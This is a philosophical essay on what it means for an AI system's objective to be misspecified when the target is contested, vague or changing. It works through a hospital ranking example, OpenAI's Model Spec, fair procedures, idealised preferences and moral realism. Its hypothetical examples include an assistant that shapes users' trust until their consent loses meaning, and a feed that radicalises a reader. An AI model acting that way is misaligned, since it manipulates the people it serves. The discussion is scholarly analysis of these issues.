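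Korinek and Balwit respond that a group can have a *partial ordering*. For example, its members may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B and C compare. On their account, a system is socially misaligned if it contradicts the part of the ordering on which people agree, and the disputed part provides no instruction. T(P, t) can therefore be incomplete and still useful. They add that larger groups will tend to agree on less, so a city's target may be less complete than a club's.

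They also distinguish two reasons why a group may have no preferred option. People may agree that the operator should be free to choose, as when they let firms compete, or they may be in an unresolved conflict. In either case, a system that picks B over C departs from no group target, but if people are in conflict, the choice will probably anger somebody.

The partial ordering is only secure if everyone agrees. Korinek and Balwit would relax this to near-universal agreement, so that a few dissenters can't prevent the group from having a preference. But suppose ten people rank ten options in the same circular order, each starting one place further along. Then nine of the ten prefer option 1 to option 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on, until nine prefer 10 to 1. The group's preferences again form a cycle, even with 90% agreement on every step. Real groups rarely have preferences like these,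 but somebody still has to choose the threshold and decide whose dissent to ignore. A board can avoid these problems by passing a resolution, if its rules treat a resolution as the hospital's decision.

### Cases nobody thought about

The most difficult gaps occur within one person. Patient C transfers from another hospital, where he had already waited for months. He scores 6 for urgency. The program counts waiting only from the day he joined this list, which gives him 1 out of 10. If it counted the earlier months, he would score 8. Under the doctor's weights, his total is 5.0 without those months and 6.4 with them. Patient B's total is 5.8, so C ranks ahead of B only if the earlier months count. The doctor has never considered whether they should. Is the formula misspecified?

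One could say that T(P, t) has no value here, so there is no error yet. Or one could fill the gap with whatever the doctor would say if somebody asked her, but her answer may depend on how they phrased the question. Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* goes further and uses what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. This would fill many more gaps, but with wishes that perhaps nobody has yet, and different methods of extrapolation could yield different ones. Christiano admits that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

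The dismayed version of Mark's story has the same difficulty. Korinek and Balwit say that he did not anticipate the system's effect on political views. If he already cared about polarisation, his objective was wrong on the day he launched it. But perhaps he had no view until he heard the news. Then T(Mark, launch) did not cover polarisation, and the objective could not depart from it on that point. This would not be preference drift either, because drift requires two different targets and Mark had no target on polarisation before the news. The objective is misspecified for him from the day he forms a view.

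Such gaps in a target matter more as systems become more general. LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as models spread to more uses and affect more kinds of people, partly because the models must then behave well in more contexts. The doctor could settle the question of transferred patients in an afternoon, and her formula has only two inputs. A company that runs a general chatbot cannot anticipate everything its users will ask, so its target is likely to leave out much of what the chatbot does.

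## The reply that some errors are errors on every view

The hospital may never decide whether the doctor or the administrator controls its waiting list. Even so, if two patients are in the wrong order by the doctor's weights, the administrator's and every compromise between them, the order is wrong whoever is in charge. Someone who accepts this can call it an error without first picking a principal, and can leave the dispute about other patients open.

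The reasoning behind this reply comes from *supervaluationism*, a theory of vague words. Fine (1975) gives the classic statement of the theory in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*.

### Every way of drawing the line

Yul Brynner was bald and Mick Jagger is not, but Fine's imaginary Herbert is a borderline case. We could make "bald" precise by choosing a number of hairs as the cut-off, and many numbers would do. A cut-off is *admissible* if it fits what the word already means, so no admissible cut-off counts Jagger as bald. On Fine's account, a sentence is true if it is true for every admissible way of making it precise, false if false for every one, and otherwise neither. "Brynner is bald" is therefore true, while "Herbert is bald" is neither.

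A simpler theory would treat "indefinite" as a third value alongside true and false, and work out the value of a long sentence from the values of its parts. Fine's counterexample is a small-ish blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite too, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because wherever we draw the line between the colours, the blob can't be on both sides of it. Both sentences join two indefinite parts, so the values of the parts can't explain the difference. Fine calls this kind of logical link between borderline claims a *penumbral connection*.

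The hospital's target is ambiguous rather than vague, but Fine, who calls vagueness "ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale," applies the same rule to ambiguous sentences. They are true if they are true on each of their meanings.

### Three verdicts on the waiting list

To apply the theory to specification error, we can replace the ways of making a word precise with *admissible targets*, the targets that remain legitimate candidates while the dispute over the right one is open. In a given case, an objective is

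- definitely misspecified if its result is wrong by every admissible target,
- definitely not misspecified if its result is right by every admissible target, and
- indeterminate if its result is right by some and wrong by others.

Suppose everyone at the hospital accepts that urgency should have a weight between 0.4 and 0.8. This range includes the administrator's weight, the doctor's weight and every compromise between them. It also includes the 0.5 she will favour in a year, after she changes her mind. Three more patients join the list: D scores 9 for urgency and 2 for waiting, E scores 3 and 5, and F scores 3 and 1. The programmer's slip still gives urgency a weight of 0.2.

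| Pair | Totals at 0.4 | Totals at 0.8 | Totals as typed (0.2) | Verdict on the typed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.8 and 7.4 | 6.6 and 5.8 | 2.4 and 8.2 | Indeterminate |
| D and E | 4.8 and 4.2 | 7.6 and 3.4 | 3.4 and 4.6 | Definitely wrong |
| B and F | 7.4 and 1.8 | 5.8 and 2.6 | 8.2 and 1.4 | Definitely right |

The order of A and B flips when w, the weight for urgency, is 8/11 (about 0.73). That is inside the range, so it is open to dispute whether the slip in the typed formula puts them in the wrong order. D's total is 2 + 7w and E's is 5 − 2w, so D comes first whenever w is above 1/3, which includes the whole range. The typed formula puts E first, which is definitely wrong. We only need to check the two ends of the range, because the totals are linear in w and a patient who leads at both ends also leads at any compromise between them.

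The typed formula as a whole is also definitely misspecified, because 0.2 lies outside the range. Patient A's relative can therefore learn that the program contains a mistake, but not whether the mistake put A in the wrong place. A weight inside the range, such as 0.6, matches one admissible target exactly and differs from all the others, so no formula can be definitely correct as a whole unless only one target is admissible. Developers can still be definitely right about particular cases.

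Several indeterminate orders can together make a definite error. If the hospital counts the months that the transferred patient C had already waited elsewhere, he scores 6 for urgency and 8 for waiting. Suppose the list reads A, B, C. Putting A ahead of B requires an urgency weight above 8/11, while putting B ahead of C requires one below 1/2. Each choice is defensible by itself, but no weight produces both, so a weighted sum can't produce this list, though a system trained on past decisions by both the doctor and the administrator might. Calling the list an error assumes that the hospital must use one weight throughout. If it had let the doctor rank some pairs and the administrator others, the list might be what they agreed on.

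"Not definitely wrong" does not mean "right". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that, for a supervaluationist, proving that a statement isn't true doesn't prove that it is false. If Northpointe's and ProPublica's standards of fairness are both admissible, it is indeterminate whether COMPAS was misspecified, but Northpointe could not cite this as vindication.

### When one patient leads on everything

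The case for putting B ahead of F is stronger than the case for putting D ahead of E, because B scores higher than F on both urgency and waiting. B's lead is 2w + 8(1 − w), which is positive for every w from 0 to 1, not only from 0.4 to 0.8. Ranking F ahead of B is therefore wrong for any non-negative weights.

Economists call this relation *dominance*. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that one option does at least as well as another under every set of non-negative weights if and only if it scores at least as high on every measure. An option that scores lower on even one measure loses when that measure has all the weight.

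Dominance is closely related to a principle Vilfredo Pareto proposed at the end of the 19th century. According to Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice*, Pareto wanted a test of general welfare that relied on unanimous acceptance, so that nobody had to measure or compare how much different people gained. Dominance requires agreement among measures rather than among people. At the hospital, agreement among measures leads to agreement among people if everyone judges patients only by urgency and waiting, and nobody counts either against a patient. They will then all put B ahead of F.

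The order of D and E is definite only if people accept the scales as well as the range of weights. If the hospital rescored waiting times so that E's wait counted as 8 instead of 5 and D's stayed at 2, E would lead by 6.0 to 4.8 at an urgency weight of 0.4. B dominates F, so it would still rank higher on any scale that gives longer waits higher scores.

Foster and colleagues also measure how much doubt about the weights a ranking can survive. They start from a chosen weight w₀ and admit every weight of the form

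(1 − ε)w₀ + εw,

where w can be any weight from 0 to 1, and ε runs from 0 (complete confidence in w₀) to 1 (none). The measure is the largest ε at which the ranking never reverses. Starting from the doctor's 0.8, her preference for A over B survives only up to an ε of about 0.09. D stays ahead of E up to about 0.58, and B stays ahead of F all the way to 1.

How much remains fixed varies a great deal in practice. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines scores for health, education and standard of living. Foster and colleagues found that a significant proportion of its comparisons between countries held under any weights, but that many comparisons among the top ten countries were fragile. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, found that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements on the index between 1980 and 2013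 were not robust to the alternative weights they selected. An AI system's objective may be more or less fragile than this, but a few definite results would not justify assuming that most are definite.

### More people, less agreement

Adding admissible targets can remove definite verdicts but never create new ones. A patients' representative who wants a weight of 0.6 changes nothing, because 0.6 is already in the range. One who wants 0.3 puts E ahead of D by 4.4 to 4.1, and the typed order becomes indeterminate. So the overlap shrinks only when newcomers hold views outside the existing range, but in a large and varied public some probably will.

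The overlap can disappear even when nobody holds an extreme view. The three board members whose rankings formed a cycle were all reasonable, yet there was no pair of principles that all three ranked in the same order. But all three would presumably reject alphabetical order. People who can't agree on the best option may still agree that some options are bad, and the same kind of agreement is possible under normative ambiguity, where no policy is best for every self.

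ParetoUD relies on this sort of unanimity because it gives each of a person's possible selves a veto. If only inaction passes the test, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system. That is good advice for an app that shows people conspiracy theories. The hospital can't avoid its problem this way, because without the program its staff would still have to put either A or B first.

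### The eccentric and the saboteur

Adding one person's target can leave nothing that is an error on every view. F's brother may want F at the top whatever the scores, and a saboteur may want the healthiest patients treated first to embarrass the hospital. If their targets are admissible, even the order of B and F is indeterminate. If every patient's own wish counts, there may be no order of any two patients that everyone calls wrong.

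The natural answer is that someone's having a preference doesn't make it an admissible target. Someone who counts Mick Jagger as bald has misunderstood the word, and someone who wants the healthiest treated first to cause a scandal isn't offering a view about how a hospital should order its list. F's brother is asking for a favour and probably wouldn't propose a general rule that families choose who goes first.

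This answer is convincing for those two, but it is circular. It uses clear cases to decide which targets are admissible, then uses the admissible targets to show that those cases are clear. For "bald", English usage determines which cases are clear. A hospital can similarly appeal to medical ethics and law, but a company launching a new kind of AI system may have no established practice to appeal to.

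A hospital could instead accept a verdict when nearly everyone agrees, but even 90% agreement can lead to a cycle. Requiring unanimity prevents cycles, because if everyone ranks X above Y and Y above Z, everyone ranks X above Z. However, it also gives a veto to anyone whose target is admissible.

### Who sets the range?

Somebody had to choose 0.4 and 0.8. Strict first come, first served gives urgency no weight, and many people consider it a fair way to run a queue. If it is admissible, the typed order of D and E is no longer definitely wrong. Whoever chooses the range also gains power, because a narrower range makes more verdicts definite. LaCroix distinguishes a system's *shareholders*, such as its developers and the company that owns it, from its *stakeholders*, the people it affects. If only shareholders' targets are admissible, a system can look definitely correct because nobody asked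 the people who would object. LaCroix wants institutions through which affected communities can contest such decisions. These institutions might produce a fairer range, but somebody would still have to decide who takes part.

The edges of the range may be unclear too. Fine imagines James, who has slightly less hair than Herbert and may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Likewise, people at the hospital may be unsure whether values such as 0.35 and 0.3 are admissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers regard these higher levels of vagueness as an illusion, while those who accept them see little use in adding more categories between true and false, since each would need its own boundary.

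Perhaps the best response is to state the threshold without specifying the range. On the scores everyone accepts, E belongs ahead of D only if urgency counts for less than a third. This follows from arithmetic, so no authority has to approve it. Anyone defending the typed order then has to argue for a weight below a third, and neither the doctor nor the administrator does. Stating a threshold is harder for a system whose target can't be reduced to a number, because it may be impossible to say exactly what someone would have to believe for a chatbot's answer to be acceptable.

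Critics of supervaluationism object to this use of "definitely". If an ambiguous sentence is true on each of its meanings, they reply, this shows only that it would be true if somebody settled the meaning. By the same reasoning, if the hospital has no target, its formula would depart from any admissible target it adopted, but there is no target it departs from now. A defender can accept this and still correct the formula, since D would move ahead of E whichever admissible target the hospital chose. But this assumes that the hospital will choose an admissible target. If the board instead votes for first come, first served, it will want E ahead of D, the order that everyone called definitely wrong.

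## The reply that the target can be settled

The hospital's board could end much of this uncertainty by writing its target down. Suppose it issues a notice that urgency counts for 0.6 and waiting for 0.4. B then belongs ahead of A, by 6.6 to 5.2, and D ahead of E, by 6.2 to 3.8. The programmer's formula is misspecified because it gives urgency only 0.2, but it correctly put B ahead of A. This settles the question for patient A's relative, who probably hoped for a different answer.

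Organisations settle targets all the time, and a defender of the three categories can argue that this is enough. People need not agree on a target, or keep the same wishes for years, as long as something fixes the target for the period in question. That could be a body with authority, a procedure people accept as fair, or a standard that does not depend on anyone's present opinion, such as what they would want after reflection or what is morally right.

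### A public chain of command

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the core of the document as a *chain of command*, which ranks the sources of a model's instructions. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Each rule and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because a safety rule outranks the request, but it should generally agree to mock a user who asks for it, because that request outranks a default rule against abuse.

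An arrangement like this doesn't need one principal for the whole list, as long as each question about the list has one. The hospital's board could fix a range of weights, the head doctor could choose a weight within it, and a ward manager could decide between patients with equal totals.

OpenAI also leaves much of the content to users. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec. A model that helps someone compare job offers may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. Here the Model Spec settles who may set the target, but the user decides what it is.

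Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. It is easier to establish that a model broke a rule than that it showed poor character. But in a case that nobody foresaw, a rule may give a bad answer or none, while a description of good character offers at least some guidance.

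### Bugs and decisions

OpenAI has claimed for years that publishing its intentions helps to identify errors. After the launch of ChatGPT, users shared answers that they considered politically biased. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) responded by publishing part of the guidelines for the reviewers who rated the model's answers. Reviewers were not to favour any political group, and OpenAI called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". When the company released the Model Spec the following year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would be useful "to be clear when something is a bug vs. a decision" (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI posts Model Spec revealing how it wants AI to behave*).

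A *bug*, in this sense, is a departure from what OpenAI intends, whether the fault lies in the training objective or in what the model learned from it. If the behaviour is a *decision*, OpenAI intends it, and anyone who still objects disagrees with OpenAI about values. Mowshowitz, for example, objects that the October version no longer has a section on loving humanity. OpenAI's changes treated that section as guidance on style, and he thinks removing it was a mistake because loving humanity is not a matter of style. He understands what OpenAI decided and thinks it decided badly, so in this case the published target lets readers distinguish a value disagreement from a bug report.

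A published specification is less helpful if people disagree about what its words mean. OpenAI and a user may both want answers without political bias and still disagree about whether a given answer is biased, much as Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about whether COMPAS was biased. OpenAI wants the Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", so the Spec includes examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases, because several considerations already support the same answer. Experiments are needed to find out how often readers of such a document reach the same verdict.

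A more serious difficulty is that OpenAI can remove a bug without changing the model. The company says that when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. If it adjusts the Spec, conduct that was a bug becomes intended behaviour. That may be reasonable, since a model's behaviour can turn out to be better than what its developers wrote. But if the developer can choose the standard after seeing the result, "bug" may come to mean only behaviour that the developer would rather not defend.

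The natural safeguard is to judge conduct by the version in force at the time, which is Großmann's rule against hindsight. The rule works only if a version existed then. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* argues, in a related complaint about the first draft, that a company should set out such a document before it turns a model into a product. The hospital's notice also came too late if the board issued it only after the relative complained. She can learn from it what the order should be from now on, but not what the target was on the day the program ranked her relative.

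Even comparing a model with the version in force doesn't always identify bugs, because OpenAI writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead. A model may therefore depart from the Spec only because it hasn't yet been trained to follow it. Such a departure is a real gap between the model and the target, but OpenAI expects some of these gaps, so a user who finds one may not surprise anyone at the company.

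### What authority leaves open

A body with the authority to set a target can still set a bad one. If someone complains about how the model behaves, calling that behaviour a decision means only that OpenAI intended it, which is no reason to accept it. A user who dislikes the decision can perhaps choose another product, but people harmed by what others do with the model can't avoid the harm that way. OpenAI's control over training explains why its target prevails, but doesn't show that outsiders ought to recognise that target.

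OpenAI has partly conceded this. In 2023 it wrote that making all these choices on its own would break its commitment to avoid an undue concentration of power, and that many decisions about defaults and firm limits should be made collectively. It also argues that models should follow the chain of command rather than the company's view of what is good for society, because otherwise OpenAI would be judging morality on a very broad scale. This argument has some force for the many requests that the Spec leaves to users, but less for the rules that users can't override, since OpenAI has already judged that those matter more than what the user wants.

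The phrase "misspecified by the Model Spec" is still clear, because a model can break a published rule whether or not the rule is just. But the critic who asked whose target counts was asking partly about justice, and a precise account of what the authority requires will not satisfy someone who rejects that authority.

### Fair procedures and social roles

An authority that wants to be faithful to its users still has to decide what to be faithful to. Großmann notes that Gabriel separates five possible targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A smoker may instruct an assistant to order cigarettes, intend to smoke fewer of them, prefer to have one tonight, have an interest in stopping and value being a good example to his children. The assistant can't follow all five. In Großmann's summary, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) accept that people will continue to hold different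 values and propose that AI systems follow principles that come from a fair process.

This proposal is attractive because it gives those who lose a reason to accept the result. A voter whose candidate loses an election usually accepts the winner's right to govern without agreeing with the winner. If the doctor and the administrator both had a fair say in the weights, each can accept the outcome as the hospital's target while still wishing it were different. An objective would then be misspecified if it departed from the principles the process produced.

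*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) narrows the task of settling the target. It rejects the idea that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or a combined ranking for many people, partly because preferences change and conflict from one context to another. It argues that each system should instead meet standards that suit its social role and that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate. A tutor, a personal trainer and a news feed would have different norms, and nobody would have to work out what humanity as a whole prefers.

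A system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and a trainer gets Diana off the couch. Their scores are identical, but the roles of the system and the trainer also distinguish the two cases. People expect a personal trainer to push a tired client, while few would say that a news feed's role is to convert its readers to conspiracy theories. A norm for trainers can also stay the same while Diana's wishes go back and forth all evening.

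Roles are less helpful when nobody has settled what the role requires. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, but people may disagree about that too. Autenrieth's experts remained divided over emotional support. They were arguing about what a good AI tutor does, so telling the developer to build one would not have ended the argument.

### Asking a thousand people

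OpenAI has tried a modest form of public consultation. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. For the comparison, OpenAI prompted a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, to produce rankings by applying the Spec. When GPT-5 was the Ranker, its rankings mostly matched the participants' views. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

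The result is some evidence that a company's target and the public's can overlap a good deal, but it is weaker than it looks because the comparison depends on a model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is "inherently underspecified" and that a different model might rank differently. For example, the instruction to fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum has many possible interpretations. The ranker had also learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with the participants because of that training rather than because the text of the Spec supports what they wanted.

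The survey also left OpenAI's staff with the final say over changes to the Spec, so the participants were only advisers. Their advice can still be useful, as a public consultation can be when a minister makes the final decision. But someone who rejected OpenAI's authority before the survey would have much the same reason to reject it afterwards.

### Which procedure is fair?

Großmann considers a fair process more plausible than assuming there is a single correct set of values, but somebody still has to define the process. Suppose five people at the hospital propose weights for urgency: three doctors want 0.8, the administrator wants 0.4 and a patients' representative wants 0.3. The median is 0.8, which puts A first, while the average is 0.62, which puts B first. Both methods count everyone equally, and neither is obviously unfair.

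Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer negotiation to any such formula. They favour *contractualist* approaches, which look for principles that people with different interests could agree to. But the result of a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails, so somebody has to choose that fallback before the negotiation starts. Suppose the program keeps its faulty weight of 0.2 until everyone agrees. The patients' representative wants 0.3, so she is better off with the fault than with any agreement above 0.4, and can hold out. If the head doctor decides when talks fail, the doctors can hold out instead.

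This is another form of the regress about who chooses the principal, but it doesn't always prevent a settlement. If the five agree to use the median before anyone names a weight, those disappointed by the result have little ground for calling it illegitimate. Großmann himself accepts that useful systems can manage conflicting objectives without resolving them, though he adds that this requires continuing normative choices. A procedure can therefore settle a target among people who accept the procedure, but those who don't can dispute its authority as they would any other.

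### What people would want on reflection

Another reply is to look for a target that no vote or company can set. King Midas got exactly what he asked for and, at that moment, what he wanted. We still call his wish a mistake, presumably because he would have wished for something else if he had realized that his food would also turn to gold. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004, applies this idea to humanity by having the system follow people's improved wishes, to the extent that those wishes agree.

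On this view, an objective that everyone now approves of could still be misspecified if their approval rests on ignorance. Better information might also remove much present disagreement. If the doctor and the administrator differ only because neither has seen how quickly untreated patients get worse, they may want the same weights once they know.

They may also diverge further, and the same person may reach different conclusions depending on how we improve her. If the doctor learns every relevant medical fact, she might decide that urgency should count for 0.85, which puts A first. If she instead becomes the more sympathetic person she would like to be and listens to people who have waited for months, she might settle on 0.6, which puts B first. Yudkowsky's proposal includes both kinds of improvement, but their order and strength may affect the answer, and her present wishes don't determine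 which combination is right. Choosing an idealising procedure is a normative choice, as choosing a fair procedure is, but an idealising procedure has the further drawback that nobody can run it.

A system that acts on such guesses may also override the person it serves. The October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user might later regret an angry email, the model may say so and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. This is a good reason not to let a system act on extrapolated wishes, but it doesn't show that those wishes are the wrong standard for judging the result. A user who has the model send the email and then regrets it may fairly call it a mistake, even though the model was right to send it.

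The passage leaves Alice's case open because she told her assistant to refuse later orders for fast food, so the assistant would be acting on her instruction and not just on a prediction about her.

### Wrong even if everybody approves

*Moral realism* goes further, holding that some things are right or wrong independently of what anyone thinks or would think. If it is true, an AI system's objective could be wrong even if every principal approved of it after endless reflection. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. Some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record suggests that matching AI systems to human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. If a society that approved of slavery built a machine to administer it, the society would get what it wanted, but we would still say that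 something was wrong with the machine's objective.

But it is doubtful that its fault was misspecification. Suppose everybody in a hospital, including the patients, believes that members of a minority should go last, and the programmer forgets to include that rule. The formula then has a specification error, because it departs from everyone's target, but the error makes it fairer. If the programmer corrects it, the formula will faithfully express an unjust wish. Moral error and specification error can therefore occur separately, and using one word for both would hide the fact that fixing one may produce the other.

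The two coincide if a principal actually wants the system to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Dale and Saad call this an *indirect* normative target, because it picks out values without listing them. If the board told the programmer to rank patients fairly, and meant it, an unfair formula misses the board's own target. The doctor and the administrator would then share a target and disagree about what fairness requires. Their disagreement would be about moral facts rather than about values, and at least one of them would be mistaken. This would simplify the problem, but only for principals who are prepared to defer to the moral truth over their own convictions, and perhaps few are.

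We would also need a way to know the moral truth. Dale and Saad examine *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which hold that natural selection shaped our values and had no tendency to make them true. They adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it. If evolution produced our values the way the pill produced your belief, we have no justification for them either.

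The conclusion of the most ambitious version is that our values are deeply mistaken, beyond correction. The pill supports only the weaker conclusion that they are unjustified, although if there are very many possible moralities, we would be lucky to have the right one. Telling an AI system to follow the true moral theory doesn't avoid the ambitious argument, as Dale and Saad point out, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. They describe these arguments as extremely controversial, and in milder versions our values may be correctable or only slightly off. Still, a target that nobody can identify doesn't help the hospital with its list. There would be a fact about whether the formula was wrong, but nobody could use it to correct the formula.

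*Constructivism* is a position between reflection and realism. Sharon Street, who developed one of the best-known debunking arguments, holds that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's own moral attitudes. This makes moral facts easier to discover, since we already have the attitudes, but the choice of procedure again determines what they are.

### What "misspecified" would mean

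The table sets out how each source of a target would change the verdicts.

| Source of the target | An objective is misspecified if it departs from | When people disagree | When wishes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | What the authorised body wants | Dissenters object to the decision | The old target stands until the body amends it |
| Fair procedure | The principles the procedure produced | Losers may accept the result or dispute the procedure | The old principles stand until people repeat the procedure |
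| Reflection | What people would want if better informed and more as they wish to be | Only disagreement that survives reflection counts | A new wish counts only as evidence of what they would want |
| Moral truth | What is right, whatever anyone wants | At least one side is mistaken | The basic standard stays the same, though circumstances may alter what it requires |

These are different senses of the word, so a debate can go wrong when people switch between them. A critic can show that a model's objective is unjust without showing that OpenAI made a technical error, so OpenAI does not answer the critic by showing that it made none.

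Defining "settled" by authority or procedure is more useful for identifying specification errors, because people can find out what a body decided or what a procedure produced. But a target settled in this way can still be bad. Defining "settled" by reflection or moral truth addresses that problem, but at present neither gives engineers a standard to check the objective against. It seems better to reserve "misspecified" for departures from a target that somebody has adopted, and to describe a bad target as bad rather than misspecified.

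### The specification trap

There is a general argument against fixing the content of a target at all. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, combines three philosophical problems to argue that no fixed set of values, whether a reward function or a written constitution, is enough by itself to keep a highly capable system aligned in new circumstances:

- The *is-ought gap*, from David Hume, is that facts alone never entail what ought to happen. A record that someone chose option A may reflect a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and more records of the same kind won't tell us whether the choice was right.
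- *Value pluralism*, from Isaiah Berlin, is the view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. There is then no correct set of weights to discover.
- The *extended frame problem*, Spizzirri's own extension of an older puzzle about relevance, is that a system changes the world for which people wrote its values, so the words in them come to mean something else.

His example of the last problem is consent. Developers train an assistant to obtain users' consent, by which they mean explicit approval, before it takes serious actions. After years of daily use, people trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still obtains approval, but it may have shaped the trust behind that approval, a possibility nobody considered when writing the rule.

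Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. Developers can respond to pluralism by keeping several objectives side by side instead of adding them up, but the system can't act without some way of choosing between them. Developers can't derive that choice from behavioural data, because of the is-ought gap, and the objectives may change meaning as the system operates. He claims only that the known remedies fail together, not that he has proved no fixed specification could work.

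The argument is strongest against anyone who claims to have captured human values in a formula, and weaker against the hospital's notice. The board can adopt 0.6 without believing it is the correct weight, just as a country can choose a side of the road to drive on. Pluralism implies that the board could not have discovered its weight, but the board didn't claim to have discovered it. The extended frame problem still applies to the notice. If patients learn how the program scores them and start joining the list early to build up waiting time, a long wait will no longer mean what it did when the board chose the weight.

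Spizzirri's remedy is revision. He objects to *closed* specifications, which are no longer revised in response to what happens under them, though he accepts that they are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. The Model Spec is not closed. OpenAI replaced the version of 18 August 2026 after 72 days and wants to be able to revise the document without making it "an unstable moving target". Each revision is explicit, and between revisions there is a definite text by which to judge a model, so a defender can argue that a target may be settled for a period without being fixed forever.

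But if a company revises a specification in response to a system's effects, those effects can also weaken the specification. Suppose that users get used to an assistant that flatters them and ask for a default that permits more flattery, and that the company agrees. A year later they are used to that too. Someone who checked each model against the version then in force would find no bug at any stage, even if the latest version allows conduct that the first one prohibited. Anyone who compared those two versions would see the difference, but would still have to decide whether the company had corrected its target or had merely grown used to the behaviour.

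## Whether a discovered mistake can be told from a change of mind

The same doubt can arise over a single output. Patient C waited for months at another hospital before he transferred, but the program ignores those months, so it puts him behind patient B. The head doctor looks at the list and says, "That is not what I wanted."

She may have meant the earlier months to count all along, in which case the formula was misspecified from the start. She may once have thought that they shouldn't count and have since changed her mind, which is preference drift. She may have had no view until she saw C's name. Or she may be tired and would say the opposite tomorrow. Her words are the same in every case, and she may not know herself which is true. A critic can say that a distinction nobody can apply isn't worth much, and that if she had no view before she saw C's name, the formula couldn't have misstated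 an earlier one.

### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists have some evidence that people often form their preferences when asked about them. Slovic (1995) reviews it in *The Construction of Preference* and borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Likewise, people could report their preferences with some distortion, know them directly, or create them by answering. Slovic thinks the research best fits the third possibility.

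Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet asked more for the second. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result with an experiment designed to address thirteen possible objections, and found the same reversals.

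An experiment on road safety is closer to designing an objective. When people chose between two safety programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

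The head doctor might be similar. Her choices between pairs of patients could fit a weight of 0.8 for urgency. But if the programmer asks how many points of waiting make up for one point of urgency, she might say one and a half, which implies a weight of 0.6. Patient A ranks ahead of B under the first weight but behind B under the second. If neither method is better at revealing what she wants, then whether a formula with 0.6 is misspecified for her depends on which method is used. The typed weight of 0.2 is wrong by both methods, though.

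Slovic applies this view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. He also reports that two teams eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people chose repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Such practice may uncover what people really prefer or only teach them to be consistent.

In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Itamar Simonson accepts that preference construction often matters but thinks much of the evidence for it reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, he thinks inherent preferences are common and some are dormant. Someone who tastes coriander for the first time may hate it at once, and would probably have hated it last year too. She could naturally tell the cook that this wasn't what she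 wanted, even though she had never thought about coriander before.

*Values and preferences* separates constructed preferences that change with the context from those that a person calculates when choosing. A calculated preference is like the product of 17 and 24, which is 408 before anyone works it out. If the doctor's view of patient C follows from reasons she already had, she has calculated it, and it is fair to say that the formula missed her target. The preferences in the casino bets were of the first kind, because they changed with the question.

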